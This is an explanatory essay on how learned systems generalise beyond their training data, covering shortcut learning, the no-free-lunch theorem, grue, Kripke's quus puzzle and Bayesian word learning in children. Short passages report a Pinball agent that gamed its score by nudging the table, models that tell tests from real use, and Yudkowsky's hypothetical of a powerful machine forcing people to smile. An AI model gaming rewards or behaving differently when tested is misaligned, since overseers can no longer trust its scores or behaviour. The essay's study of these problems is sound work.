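# Can a learned system generalise as people do? Training data and intended concepts

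## What is the gap between training data and an intended concept?

Machine learning means building a computer system from examples instead of written rules. Engineers use it mostly where nobody can write the rules. For example, no one has a workable definition of a boat in terms of pixel colours, but almost anyone can sort photographs into those that show a boat and those that do not, and a system can learn from the sorted photographs. It must then classify photographs that were not among them. The way it extends the examples to new cases is its generalisation. The intended concept is the category, rule or goal that its designers meant the examples to convey. A system's generalisation can differ from the intended concept even if the system does well on every test its designers give it.

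Suppose the designers want a boat detector and collect 10,000 photographs, half of which show a boat. In 4,900 of the 5,000 boat pictures, the boat is on water. Of the other 5,000, which show things like cars, dogs and kitchens, 4,900 contain no water. The rule "answer yes if there is a boat" gets all 10,000 right, but the rule "answer yes if there is water" gets 9,800 right without any reference to boats. The rules agree on a yacht at sea and a car in a street, and disagree on a dinghy on a trailer and an empty lake. Only 200 of the pictures are of the kind on which they disagree. Those 200 are evidence against the water rule, but a system can also get them right by storing them as exceptions. If the designers had photographed boats only at sea and everything else only on land, both rules would have matched every label.

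Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, found something close to this in a working system. They compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of photographs in twenty classes. One was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older method that summarises the statistics of small patches across the whole image, and the other was a deep neural network. On "boat", the Fisher-vector classifier reached an average precision (a measure of how reliably it ranks boat pictures above the rest) of 70.88 per cent and the network reached 77.20, a small gap compared with the 24 points between them on "sheep". Bach and colleagues then divided each classifier's score for a picture among the pixels and drew the shares as a heatmap. Most of the network's score for "boat" came from the boat itself, while most of the Fisher-vector classifier's score came from the water underneath.

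They expected the Fisher-vector classifier to do much worse on boats out of the water, and Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, later made the same point about sailing boats on trailers. Both are predictions from heatmaps, not test results. The evidence is better for horses in the same collection, where about a fifth of the pictures had a source tag in a corner. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, cut the tag out of horse pictures, and the Fisher-vector classifier's prediction weakened markedly while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". So two systems with nearly equal scores on a class can follow quite different rules, and one of those rules may well be the one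 people wanted.

### Training on examples and on rewards

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable settings, its parameters. In the boat detector the input x is a list of pixel values and the output f(x) is a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability of a boat. The parameters start at random values, so the first outputs are worthless. Training repeats one step many times: run a labelled photograph through the formula, measure how far the output lies from the label (1 for a boat, 0 for none), and shift each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Over n photographs this drives down the average error

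(1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the label of photograph xᵢ and the loss is whatever measure of error the designers chose. Their idea of a boat enters this sum only through the labels, and a formula that responds to water makes the sum almost as small as one that responds to boats. What, then, settles the final parameters? Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, name the starting values, the learning rule, the training cases, and the way the designers encode inputs and outputs as numbers. Anything in that list that makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data is part of its inductive bias.

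Where nobody can label the right answer in advance, designers can train on rewards. The system's actions receive a score, and a learning rule adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring choices more likely. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network trained this way that outscored people at the Atari game Pinball. It brought the ball near a high-scoring switch without using the flippers, then nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. A real table would tilt after a few such shoves and end the turn. The boat detector's training labels were all correct and its fault appeared only with new pictures, whereas the pinball score rewarded nudging during training as well as afterwards.

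### Held-out tests and changed conditions

A system with enough parameters could store the training pictures and their labels. To guard against this, designers shuffle the collection, train on one part and test on the other, which is called a held-out test. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same training distribution, that is, the same range of cases in the same proportions. A detector that had only memorised would fail such a test. The water rule passes, because about 98 per cent of the held-out pictures also have water where there is a boat and none where there is not. The score measures how well the rule will do on new pictures of the same kind.

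If a customer installs the detector in a boatyard, where nearly every boat stands on a trailer, the pictures will be out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from the training examples. This change in conditions is called a distribution shift. The water rule would now miss nearly every boat, while the boat rule would work as before.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a small example of this gap in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes were placed elsewhere, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where each shape appeared and not what it looked like. At least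 three rules fit the original pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A test with the same arrangement cannot show which rule the network learned. People typically go by shape, and Geirhos and colleagues call that the intended solution, though they grant that what counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". They call the network's rule a shortcut, meaning a rule that works on the training distribution through a correlation that is not part of the intended concept. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have learned this particular shortcut, so the same pictures would have produced a different rule in a different learner.

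Such behaviour is also commonly called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that, around 1900, seemed to do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans took cues from his questioners' faces and failed when he could not see them.

Language models complicate this picture because their training comes in stages that use very different material. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text piece by piece. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word is the right answer. In post-training, developers use demonstrations and rewards to turn the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Fine-tuning is the general term for further training of an existing model on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that gains in capability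 increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. They also note that models more often distinguish a test from real use. This is a problem for anyone who relies on test scores, because being tested can itself become another difference in conditions.

The boat detector above started from random numbers, whereas a language model is trained on its later examples after pretraining on text that mentions boats in sheds, on trailers, in museums and in bottles. It may therefore learn something quite different from the same 10,000 examples.

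### From the tank story to *Magical Categories*

The worry is older than alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, long-standing critics of AI, raised it about neural networks. A network should give the same output for further inputs "of the same type", but they asked what counts as the same type. The designer has one definition in mind. If the network produces something unexpected, they argue, one could say that it failed to generalise, but one could equally say that it had been following a different definition all along and that the difference had not shown until then.

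They illustrated this with what they called a legend. The army trains a network to spot tanks among trees, and it succeeds even on photographs held back from training, but it fails completely on a new set. Somebody then notices that all the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

The event probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online investigation, gathers versions of the story going back to 1992 and finds no primary source for any of them. The versions disagree on most details, including which country owned the tanks and whether the network had picked up on cloud, shadow or the development of the film. The story most likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled in 2013 that about fifty years earlier, after a talk on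 a network that detected tanks, he had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody is known to have checked whether he was right. The same investigation argues that the story exaggerates a real but modest problem, since modern training sets are large and varied and engineers routinely alter the brightness of pictures during training. Because the story is unverified, it is not evidence, and the horse tags are a better example because researchers tested their effect by removing and inserting them by hand.

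Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the story into alignment writing in 2008 with *Magical Categories*. His version has the tanks under cloud and the empty forest in sunshine, and he added that it "might or might not be fact". He was mainly arguing against Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then build the result into more powerful machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky had objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than any person and would certainly not be fooled by tiny pictures of smiles.

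*Magical Categories* argues that the difficulty lies in deciding whether a molecular smiley should count as a smile, not in telling it from a human smile, which is easy because the two differ in almost every respect. If the training set has smiles in one class and frowns, cats, a boat and a car in the other, the machine may later encounter galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smileys. One classification groups the molecular smileys with the smiles and another groups them with the frowns and cats, yet both agree with every label in the training set. Yudkowsky shows how little the labels determine by counting the possible classifications. A black-and-white image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into yes and no. The machine's method of induction determines which classification it adopts, but the correct one depends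 on what people want.

In his view, the proposal would fail even if the machine had a flawless concept of a smile. While the machine was weak, it could obtain smiles only by pleasing people, so the proposal would seem to work. Once it was powerful, it could force their faces into fixed smiles.

The argument establishes a serious possibility, but it does not show how often the inductive bias of an actual learner departs from what its users want. Counting possible concepts cannot show this, because learners do not choose among them at random. The deep network of 2015 could also have relied on either the boat or the water, and the heatmaps suggest it relied on the boat. This is slight evidence against Dreyfus and Dreyfus's conclusion that a network must share the brain's size, architecture and initial connections, and even its socialisation, to share our sense of a suitable generalisation. (Their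 earlier essay, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, went further and required human needs, emotions and a humanlike body.) The network met none of those conditions, though one class in one collection of photographs is weak evidence against so broad a claim.

### Commonsense generalisation, and three separate questions

"Continue this sequence" puzzles have more than one possible answer, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out, but most people share a sense of which answer is simple and reasonable. Commonsense generalisation similarly means extending a set of examples in the way most people would find obvious. Shown the 10,000 photographs, most people would call the dinghy on its trailer a boat, but not the empty lake. They sometimes disagree, for example about whether a surfboard is a boat, and their answers change with their purpose. Yudkowsky remarks that someone sorting artworks may find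 it obvious that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint.

Arguments about generalisation often mix three questions that need different evidence. One is which rule the system learned. This question is about the system alone, and researchers answer it by changing the conditions, editing pictures as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, or looking inside the network.

To tell whether the rule a system has learned matches the concept people intended, one must know both the rule and what they intended. For example, a harbour office that charges for moorings may want to count only boats that are afloat. A detector that reports a dinghy on a trailer as a boat would then follow common sense but still be wrong for the office.

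A system that has the intended concept may still not act on it. Suppose the office later trains a language model on the records of hurried clerks, who never entered boats on trailers, and rewards it for matching those records. The model may be able to explain that a boat on a trailer is a boat and that the office now wants it counted, but the reward still favours leaving it out. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Hibbard may have been right about what a very capable machine could recognise, but he left open what the machine would do with that distinction.

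## Why do examples alone not settle what was meant?

Suppose the boat detector receives only three facts about each photograph: whether it contains a hull, whether it contains water, and whether the sun is out. There are then eight possible inputs, and 2^8 = 256 ways to label them "boat" or "not boat". The designers supply two examples: a photograph with a hull, water and sunshine, labelled "boat", and a photograph with none of them, labelled "not boat". Each of the other six inputs could take either label, so 2^6 = 64 labellings agree with both examples.

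The 64 labellings include the rules "hull", "water" and "sunshine", as well as "hull and water" and "at least two of the three". Most of the others have no short name. For a dinghy on a trailer on a sunny day (hull, no water, sun), 32 of the labellings give "boat" and 32 give "not boat", and every other unseen input splits them just as evenly. Each further example halves the number of labellings, but those that remain are still evenly split on every unseen input. After seven examples, two labellings are left, and they disagree about the eighth input, so examples alone single out one rule only when there is no case left to generalise to.

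### An average over every possible rule

Whatever answers a learner gives for the six unseen inputs, exactly one of the 64 labellings agrees with all of them. Each answer is right under 32 labellings and wrong under the other 32, so the learner averages three mistakes in six, the same as guessing by coin toss. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, do a similar count for a learner that must sort bowls of oatmeal into tasty and not tasty by temperature, colour and smell.

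David Wolpert proved the general result, the no-free-lunch theorem, in the 1990s. Let there be m possible inputs, and let a target function f give each of them its correct label, 0 or 1. A learner A receives the labels of n inputs, with n smaller than m, and returns a rule for all of them. Let E(A, f) be the share of the inputs outside the training set that this rule gets wrong. Then for every learner A, and whichever n inputs it trains on,

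(1/2^m) · Σ E(A, f) = 1/2,

where the sum runs over all 2^m target functions. Averaged uniformly over all target functions, then, no learner beats another on unseen inputs.

The theorem also covers ways of choosing between learners. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines two scientists who test the same methods on held-out data. One adopts the method with the best score, and the other adopts the method with the worst. Averaged over all target functions, they do equally well on unseen inputs.

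Nobody would choose a boat detector that way, because giving all 64 labellings equal weight amounts to assuming that a separate coin flip decides the label of each unseen input. The seen cases then carry no information about the unseen ones, so all learners are equally bad. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, argue that the uniform average assumes from the outset that learning is impossible.

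Wolpert uses the uniform average as a tool, not as a description of the actual world. He argues that a learner's success depends on how well its preferences match the distribution of problems it meets. He adds that knowing only that the actual distribution is uneven does not justify choosing a particular learner, since the unevenness could favour a different one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert needs to justify starting from the uniform distribution. They keep a weaker result that does not depend on an average. For any fixed procedure that derives a rule from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other procedure does well. Every such learner therefore has an inductive bias that is unsuited to some situations.

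That weaker result is enough here. When designers train a system on examples of what they mean, the possible target functions are the concepts that people actually have, which are a tiny and very uneven selection from all the labellings. The theorem doesn't rule out that a learner with much the same preferences as people could do very well from a few examples, but it does mean that those preferences have to come from somewhere other than the examples.

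### Grue and quus

Philosophers reached the same gap by a different route. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954) Nelson Goodman invented a colour word. Fix a future time t, say the start of 2040. An object is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and every one of them is also grue. The same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", yet for an emerald that miners first bring up in 2041 one predicts green and the other blue. (No emerald has to change colour at t.)

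Goodman argued that the definition of "grue" mentions a date only because we treat "green" and "blue" as basic words. He introduced a partner word, "bleen", for things that are examined before t and are blue, or are not examined before t and are green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and would complain that "green" is the trick word because its definition mentions a date. Richard Swinburne objected that people can see that a thing is green without knowing the date, but need the date to tell that it is grue. This difference is real, but it depends on what the observer's senses respond to. A device with a clock wired into its colour sensor could report grue directly and would need to look up the date to report green.

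Goodman's own solution was that people extend a word to new cases when it is entrenched, meaning that they have often used it in successful predictions. "Green" has a long record of such predictions and "grue" has none. Entrenchment describes human habits fairly well, but it is a weaker reason to expect green emeralds in 2041, since all the successes in the record date from before t. It also doesn't help with the boat detector, because "water" is as entrenched as "boat". A network that starts from random numbers has no record of past predictions, but a language model acquires one indirectly from text in which people constantly use "green" and hardly ever use "grue".

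With emeralds one can at least wait until 2041 and look. Saul Kripke's puzzle, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), leaves nothing to wait for, because it concerns what somebody meant. Imagine a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who now works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant quus:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

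All the person's earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit addition. If the person meant quus, then 5 is the answer that agrees with their past use. Kripke calls it crazy to suggest that the person meant quus, but asks what fact about the person makes the suggestion false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) considers what could make it true that a person means addition by "plus" rather than quus, a function that matches addition in every case they have met so far. A general instruction for adding would not settle this, because its words are as open to odd readings as "plus" is. The entry also raises three problems for the proposal that meaning addition is being disposed to give the sum. First, people have no disposition at all for numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so quus could differ from addition there. Second, people are disposed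 to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19 is wrong about addition, but on this account would be right about some other function. Third, what a person means determines how they should answer, which can't be read off from how they are disposed to answer.

The sceptic allows the person perfect memory and full access to their own mind, so the difficulty does not come from missing information. The sceptic concludes that no fact makes it true that anyone means one thing rather than another by a word, and that the idea of meaning "vanishes into thin air". Kripke himself found that conclusion intolerable and looked for a tolerable way to accept the argument.

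The designers of the boat detector are in a similar position. They may never have thought about ships in bottles when they collected their photographs. If they hadn't, even a system that could read their minds that day would not learn whether a ship in a bottle should count as a boat. Yet most people feel that the designers would have wanted a particular answer.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument to language models, with the training data in place of a person's past sums. They also tested models on addition problems longer than any in their training. Accuracy was nearly perfect up to the training length and collapsed beyond it, much as if the models had learned a kind of quus. Kripke's argument applies to people as much as to machines, so it cannot show that machines are worse off. The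 collapse is evidence of a difference between them, though perhaps not of a different rule. People also get long sums wrong when they tire or lose track of digits, but they still mean addition. Barman and colleagues reply that such causes should produce a gradual decline rather than a sudden one. But they also cite findings that success on longer sums depends strongly on how a network encodes the positions of the digits, so an awkward encoding might account for some of the drop.

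### Simplicity and the language of description

At first, grue and quus strike most people as needlessly complicated. Perhaps a learner should adopt the simplest rule that fits the examples. Making this exact requires a measure of simplicity, and the best known is Kolmogorov complexity. For a general-purpose programming language L, the complexity of a hypothesis h, written K_L(h), is the length in bits of the shortest program in L that produces h.

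The measure depends on L, but only up to a limit. For any two general-purpose languages L and M there is a constant c such that, for every hypothesis h,

|K_L(h) − K_M(h)| ≤ c.

This is because a program in M will run in L with an interpreter for M in front of it, and the interpreter's length is the same for every program. So c is roughly the length of the longer of the two interpreters (for L written in M, or for M written in L) and does not grow with h. The choice of language therefore makes little proportional difference for very complex hypotheses, and people sometimes take this to show that simplicity is objective.

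The invariance theorem does not help with grue. Suppose the green hypothesis takes 100 bits in language L and the grue hypothesis takes 130. In a language M with "grue" and "bleen" built in, those figures could be reversed. The theorem permits this whenever c is at least 30, since each figure changes by only 30 bits. Interpreters for real languages take thousands of bits, so the theorem's bound is too loose to determine which of two hypotheses is shorter when they differ only by a clause.

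The constant does limit how many extra mistakes a bad choice of language can cause, provided someone keeps correcting the learner. Suppose an idealised learner gives each hypothesis a starting weight of 2^(−K), with programs coded so that the weights sum to at most 1. It predicts by weighted vote and discards each hypothesis that turns out wrong. Every mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, because hypotheses holding at least half of it predicted wrongly. The true hypothesis always keeps its weight of 2^(−K), so the learner can make at most K mistakes. A different language adds at most c to that number. This guarantee holds even though no program can compute K in general. But it limits only the total number of mistakes over a lifetime of corrections, not when they happen. If c is several thousand, it allows several thousand mistakes after the designers have stopped watching.

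Wolpert similarly argues that attempts to refute his theorem with this kind of mathematics assume a particular distribution over problems, one that favours short programs, and then show that some learners do better under it.

Kripke and, later, Crispin Wright also object that people know what they themselves mean by "plus" without comparing hypotheses about their past behaviour, so their knowledge cannot rest on simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this objection to other accounts of this type as well. It seems right for the speaker, but it has less force for a learner trained on somebody else's examples, who has to infer what was meant and might reasonably use simplicity as a clue.

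How well simplicity indicates the intended concept depends on the language in which the learner expresses its rules. In English, "boat" is one short word. In terms of pixel colours, a rule for a rippled blue-grey texture along the bottom of the picture is probably much shorter than any rule for boats. Researchers have measured a preference for simple functions in neural networks, but a network with that preference can still learn to detect water instead of boats.

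### Similarity and natural kinds

W. V. Quine argued in his 1969 essay *Natural Kinds* that what people learn from examples depends on an innate sense of which things resemble each other. By that sense, two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one. Teaching by example works because different people's senses of similarity are close enough to each other. The same sense also helps people make good predictions about things such as emeralds. Quine suggested that this is due to natural selection, since creatures whose sense of similarity led to good predictions left more descendants. He also noted that people revise their groupings as they learn more, and that selection does not explain this ability.

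Natural selection cannot answer Goodman, though, because it too works only on past cases. Ancestors whose sense of similarity followed grue would have done just as well until t. Quine does explain why people agree with each other, which he attributes to their shared ancestry. An artificial network lacks that ancestry, and its sense of similarity comes from its architecture and training. It might still resemble the human one for other reasons, as those who expect learners to converge on the same concepts believe, but Quine's account neither implies this nor rules it out.

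David Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that when use leaves several candidates for what a word means, the word refers to the most natural of them. By natural properties he meant those that mark real similarities between things in the world. Electric charge is perfectly natural, and green is less natural than charge but more natural than grue. Lewis counted quadding as less natural than adding, "worse by a disjunction", because adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get large and quadding is doing something different.

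If Lewis is right, naturalness belongs to the world and is the same for every species, which is encouraging for artificial learners. A machine that was good at finding the structure of things would tend to prefer the same candidates as people, even without anything like a human childhood. But the account has well-known difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Paul Boghossian's objection that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties, such as green, and mathematical functions, such as addition. It also notes that, on this account, the speaker seems to contribute very little to what they mean. James Shaw has recently defended a related view, on which addition is the right interpretation because it is the most regular and uniform continuation. He uses "regular" and "uniform" in their everyday sense, so the answer still seems to depend on what people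 find regular.

The preference for natural properties that rules out grue can also lead a learner to a shortcut. If the boat detector's training photographs fit "boat" and "water" equally well, this preference would favour water. Water is close to a textbook example of a natural kind because it has one chemical composition, while boats are things that people build for a purpose, out of wood, steel, rubber or reeds. Many of the categories that people want machines to learn, such as weeds, spam and rudeness, are like "boat" in this respect.

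### Shared reactions and shared practice

People group things as boats, weeds or rudeness because of what they care about and do. Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose remarks on rules were the source of Kripke's puzzle, emphasised that people learn to follow rules by being trained in a custom, and that the training works because they react to it in similar ways. Stanley Cavell developed this idea in a passage quoted in the blog post *Who are we?* (2015). People learn words in some contexts, and others expect them to project those words into new ones. A child who has learned "open" from doors and boxes will later understand opening a letter, a meeting or a bank account. In Cavell's view, this happens because people share "routes of interest and feeling", including a sense of humour and a sense of what is outrageous or what counts as a rebuke, and neither a universal that everyone grasps nor a book of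 rules ensures it.

Kripke's response, which he called a sceptical solution, concedes that no fact about Jones alone makes him mean addition. The community may still say that he does, as long as his answers agree with theirs often enough and his mistakes are not bizarre. One worry is that all the sums people have ever done also fit some function that departs from addition at numbers nobody has reached, so general agreement still leaves open a function like quus that departs at larger numbers. Another objection, from Boghossian, is that the solution relies on rules for when it is correct to say that Jones means addition, and the sceptic can ask what fixes those rules.

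John McDowell thinks the sceptic is wrong to assume that a person who understands "plus" must first interpret it. If that were so, every interpretation would need another. For McDowell, someone who has learned the practice of adding simply answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57, without interpreting "plus". Critics complain that he declines to explain how meaning is possible.

These philosophers disagree about much, but on all their views the dinghy on its trailer is a boat because of how people go on to use the word, not because a formula picks it out. This is the only proposal so far that gives the boat rule a clear advantage over the water rule. It also offers the least reassurance about non-human learners. Alexander Miller, another defender of a Wittgensteinian view, writes that general facts of human nature all but guarantee that the training succeeds. Training may still succeed for a learner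 without that nature, but we would have to check. Claudine Verheggen, who builds on Donald Davidson, requires that a speaker has communicated with others about a world they share, but not that the speaker means by each word what a community means by it. That weaker condition looks easier for a machine to meet.

McDowell applied the point to words such as "cruel" and "brave", which describe and evaluate at once. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, sets out the view McDowell opposed, that such a word has a descriptive part which an outsider could master without sharing the evaluation. McDowell held that the cases people call cruel may share nothing visible to someone who does not see why cruelty matters, so such an outsider would have no basis for extending the word to a new case. If he is right, this is a serious obstacle for a learner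 with no concerns of its own. But his claim is partly about prediction, so it can be tested. A learner that sorted new and unusual cases of cruelty as people do, without sharing their concern, would count against it.

### Could records of the practice be enough?

A language model trains on an enormous written record of how people use words, though it does not grow up taking part in that practice. Besides examples of correct use, the record includes arguments about words, teachers' corrections, court rulings on what counts as a vessel, and apologies for remarks that gave offence. If shared practice fixes what "boat" means, it seems that a good enough record of the practice would convey that meaning.

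*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues on Wittgensteinian grounds that a machine may produce outputs that conform to the rule of addition without following the rule, because following a rule means taking part in a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Barman and colleagues similarly contrast a speaker, who remains answerable to other people, with a model under test, which is scored against a benchmark, an unchanging record of judgments about fixed cases.

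Whether a machine deserves to be called a rule-follower is a separate question from whether its answers in new cases match those that people would accept. A harbour office that wants its boats counted needs only the matching answers. Models also differ less from human speakers than they seem to, because developers correct them during post-training. Afterwards the correction becomes rarer or stops, whereas human speakers never entirely stop being corrected.

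*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes Steffen Koch's proposal that a name in a model's output refers to whatever the writers of the training text used it for, through a chain of communication from them to the model. The essay rejects this account and argues that the intentions behind the system's design can give its outputs meaning. On either view, a model could say something true or false about a particular boat without having taken part in human life. Neither view settles how the model will apply the word "boat" to the next unusual object.

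A more practical doubt is whether a model learns how people use a language or only the text they have produced, since it could predict its training text perfectly by memorising it. *Modelling Language* (2024) replies that the training text is a small sample of all the texts that could be written in the language, and that developers use techniques that discourage a network from memorising the sample. The network then has to find patterns that carry over to other texts, including the conventions of the language. This is plausible, and it answers the objection that a model can only repeat its training data. But it is still an argument from inductive bias. A penalty on large parameters, for instance, favours some ways of continuing the text over others, and nothing guarantees that people would continue it the same way in cases unlike any in the sample.

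Existing records also leave out cases that nobody has dealt with yet. When a firm first moors an unmanned solar-powered platform in the harbour, nobody may have decided whether it is a boat. People will settle this by arguing about fees, insurance and rights of way, and their decision will become part of what "boat" means. A model trained on everything written before then can predict the decision, perhaps quite accurately, but if it predicts wrongly, nothing in its training data made the other answer correct.

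## How do people find the intended generalisation from a few examples?

A two-year-old hears an adult say "dog" as Max, a Dalmatian, runs past. From what the child has seen, the word could mean dogs, Dalmatians, animals, spotted things, running things, Max alone or the front half of a dog. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) uses this example to point out that children of two or three can work out roughly what such a word covers from a few cases, often without being told what it does not cover. The boat detector could go wrong even with 5,000 pictures of things that are not boats, so children must bring something to the examples that the detector lacked.

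### The size principle

Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths developed a general account of such learning, which Xu and Tenenbaum applied to words. The learner has a set of hypotheses, and each hypothesis h is a group of things that the word might cover. Before any examples, h has a prior probability P(h), which expresses the learner's background understanding. After the examples X, Bayes' rule gives it a new probability:

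P(h | X) = P(X | h) · P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) · P(h′),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′. The term P(X | h) is the likelihood, the probability of meeting these examples if h is correct. Suppose the examples are a random sample of the things the word covers. If h contains |h| things, each has a chance of 1/|h| of being drawn, so n independent draws have the likelihood

P(X | h) = (1/|h|)^n

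if all the examples belong to h, and 0 otherwise. This is the size principle. It favours the smaller of two hypotheses that both fit, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Suppose the made-up word "fep" is equally likely to mean "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal", in a small world of 10 Dalmatians, 100 dogs and 1,000 animals. If one Dalmatian is called a fep, the likelihoods under the three meanings are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. These add up to 0.111, so the probability that "fep" means "Dalmatian" is now 0.1/0.111, or about 0.90. With three Dalmatians, the likelihoods are 0.001, 0.000001 and 0.000000001.

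| "Fep" means | Number of things | Before any example | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatians | 10 | 0.333 | 0.901 | 0.999 |
| dogs | 100 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.001 |
| animals | 1,000 | 0.333 | 0.009 | 0.000001 |

The second and third Dalmatians fit every hypothesis that the first one fitted, so they rule nothing out. They still make it less likely that "fep" means any dog, because it would be a suspicious coincidence if three dogs drawn at random were all Dalmatians. To decide whether a poodle is a fep, the learner adds up the probabilities of the hypotheses that include poodles. The total is 0.10 after one Dalmatian and 0.001 after three.

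All of this assumes that somebody drew the examples from the things the word covers. Suppose instead that somebody picks objects without regard to the word, and the learner then finds out whether each is a fep. Every hypothesis that fits the examples then has the same likelihood, so the three probabilities stay at a third each however many Dalmatians the learner sees.

The sampling assumption also counts against the water rule. Suppose a person sees ten photographs labelled "boat", each of a boat on water, and takes them for a random sample of what the label covers. Suppose also that one in ten photographs with water shows a boat, and that nine in ten photographs of boats show water. If the label meant water, the chance that all ten pictures had boats would be 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If it meant boats, the chance that all ten had water would be 0.9^10, about 0.35. Ordinary classifier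 training makes no use of this difference, because the average error that the boat detector minimises does not account for the absence of empty lakes from the boat pictures. The person still has to choose between "boats" and "boats on water", and the ten pictures are about three times as likely if the label means "boats on water". The knowledge that a boat pulled ashore is still a boat favours "boats".

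The prior is therefore essential, because if a learner gave equal prior probability to every possible group of objects, the size principle would always rank highest the group that contains only the examples already seen. Tenenbaum and Griffiths show how much the prior can change with the setting. A doctor who finds hormone levels of 60, 30 and 50 in three healthy patients will think a level of 47 more likely to be healthy than one of 80. If a pupil hears the same three numbers as examples of a mathematical concept, 80 will seem the more likely fit, because it is also a multiple of ten.

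### Do people reason this way?

Xu and Tenenbaum asked 22 students to help a puppet that spoke a foreign language. On each trial, the students saw one or three pictures labelled with a new word, such as "fep", and picked out the other feps from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, they chose 76 per cent of the other things of the same everyday kind (here, other breeds of dog) and 9 per cent of the things that shared only the broader category (here, other animals). After three examples as alike as three Dalmatians, they chose 16 per cent and 1 per cent. After three different kinds of dog, they chose 91 per cent of the other dogs.

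With equal priors, the students would have left out most other breeds even after only one Dalmatian. Xu and Tenenbaum explain why the students didn't by a prior preference for everyday kinds. If a learner initially considers "dogs" thirty times as probable as either alternative, the probability of "dogs" is about 0.75 after one Dalmatian, and two more raise the probability of "Dalmatians" to 0.97. A theorist can find a prior to fit almost any response to one example, so the change between one example and three is better evidence for Xu and Tenenbaum's account.

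Another experiment tested 36 children aged three and four. Some children heard the experimenter call one toy a "fep" three times, and others heard her call three nearly identical toys feps, once each. The first group extended the word to 40 per cent of the other toys of the same everyday kind, and the second group to 6 per cent. A child who only counted how often the word was paired with a certain appearance would have treated the two cases alike. The children who saw only one toy were also less willing than the adults to extend a word from a single example to the whole everyday kind, which suggests that people acquire some of this preference as they learn more words.

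John Spencer and colleagues disputed the finding in 2011, reporting that the narrowing vanished, and even reversed, when people saw the examples one after another instead of together. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran twelve versions of the experiment with 50 people each and reproduced both results. When the one-example trials came first, the narrowing was large under either kind of presentation, but it disappeared or reversed when the three-example trials came first. Lewis and Frank suggest that people who had already seen three Dalmatians did not treat a single Dalmatian shown later as the only example.

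Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed the data and found that timing has its own effect, in addition to that of the number of examples. Caplan also built a model that forms a candidate meaning from the features of the objects it is shown and revises that meaning piecemeal. The model narrows meanings as people do, without weighing a set of hypotheses against each other. This is a fair objection to taking the experiments as proof that people do Bayesian calculations, though Xu and Tenenbaum claim only to describe what people infer and why it is reasonable, not the mental process behind it.

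### What children know before the examples

Children never seem to consider some of the strange meanings of "dog". In experiments that Xu and Tenenbaum summarise, Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel found that three-year-olds took a new word to name a whole object rather than a conspicuous part of it. Psychologists call this the whole-object assumption. In another experiment, children who learned a new word for a German shepherd extended it to a poodle rather than a bone, even though dogs and bones go together.

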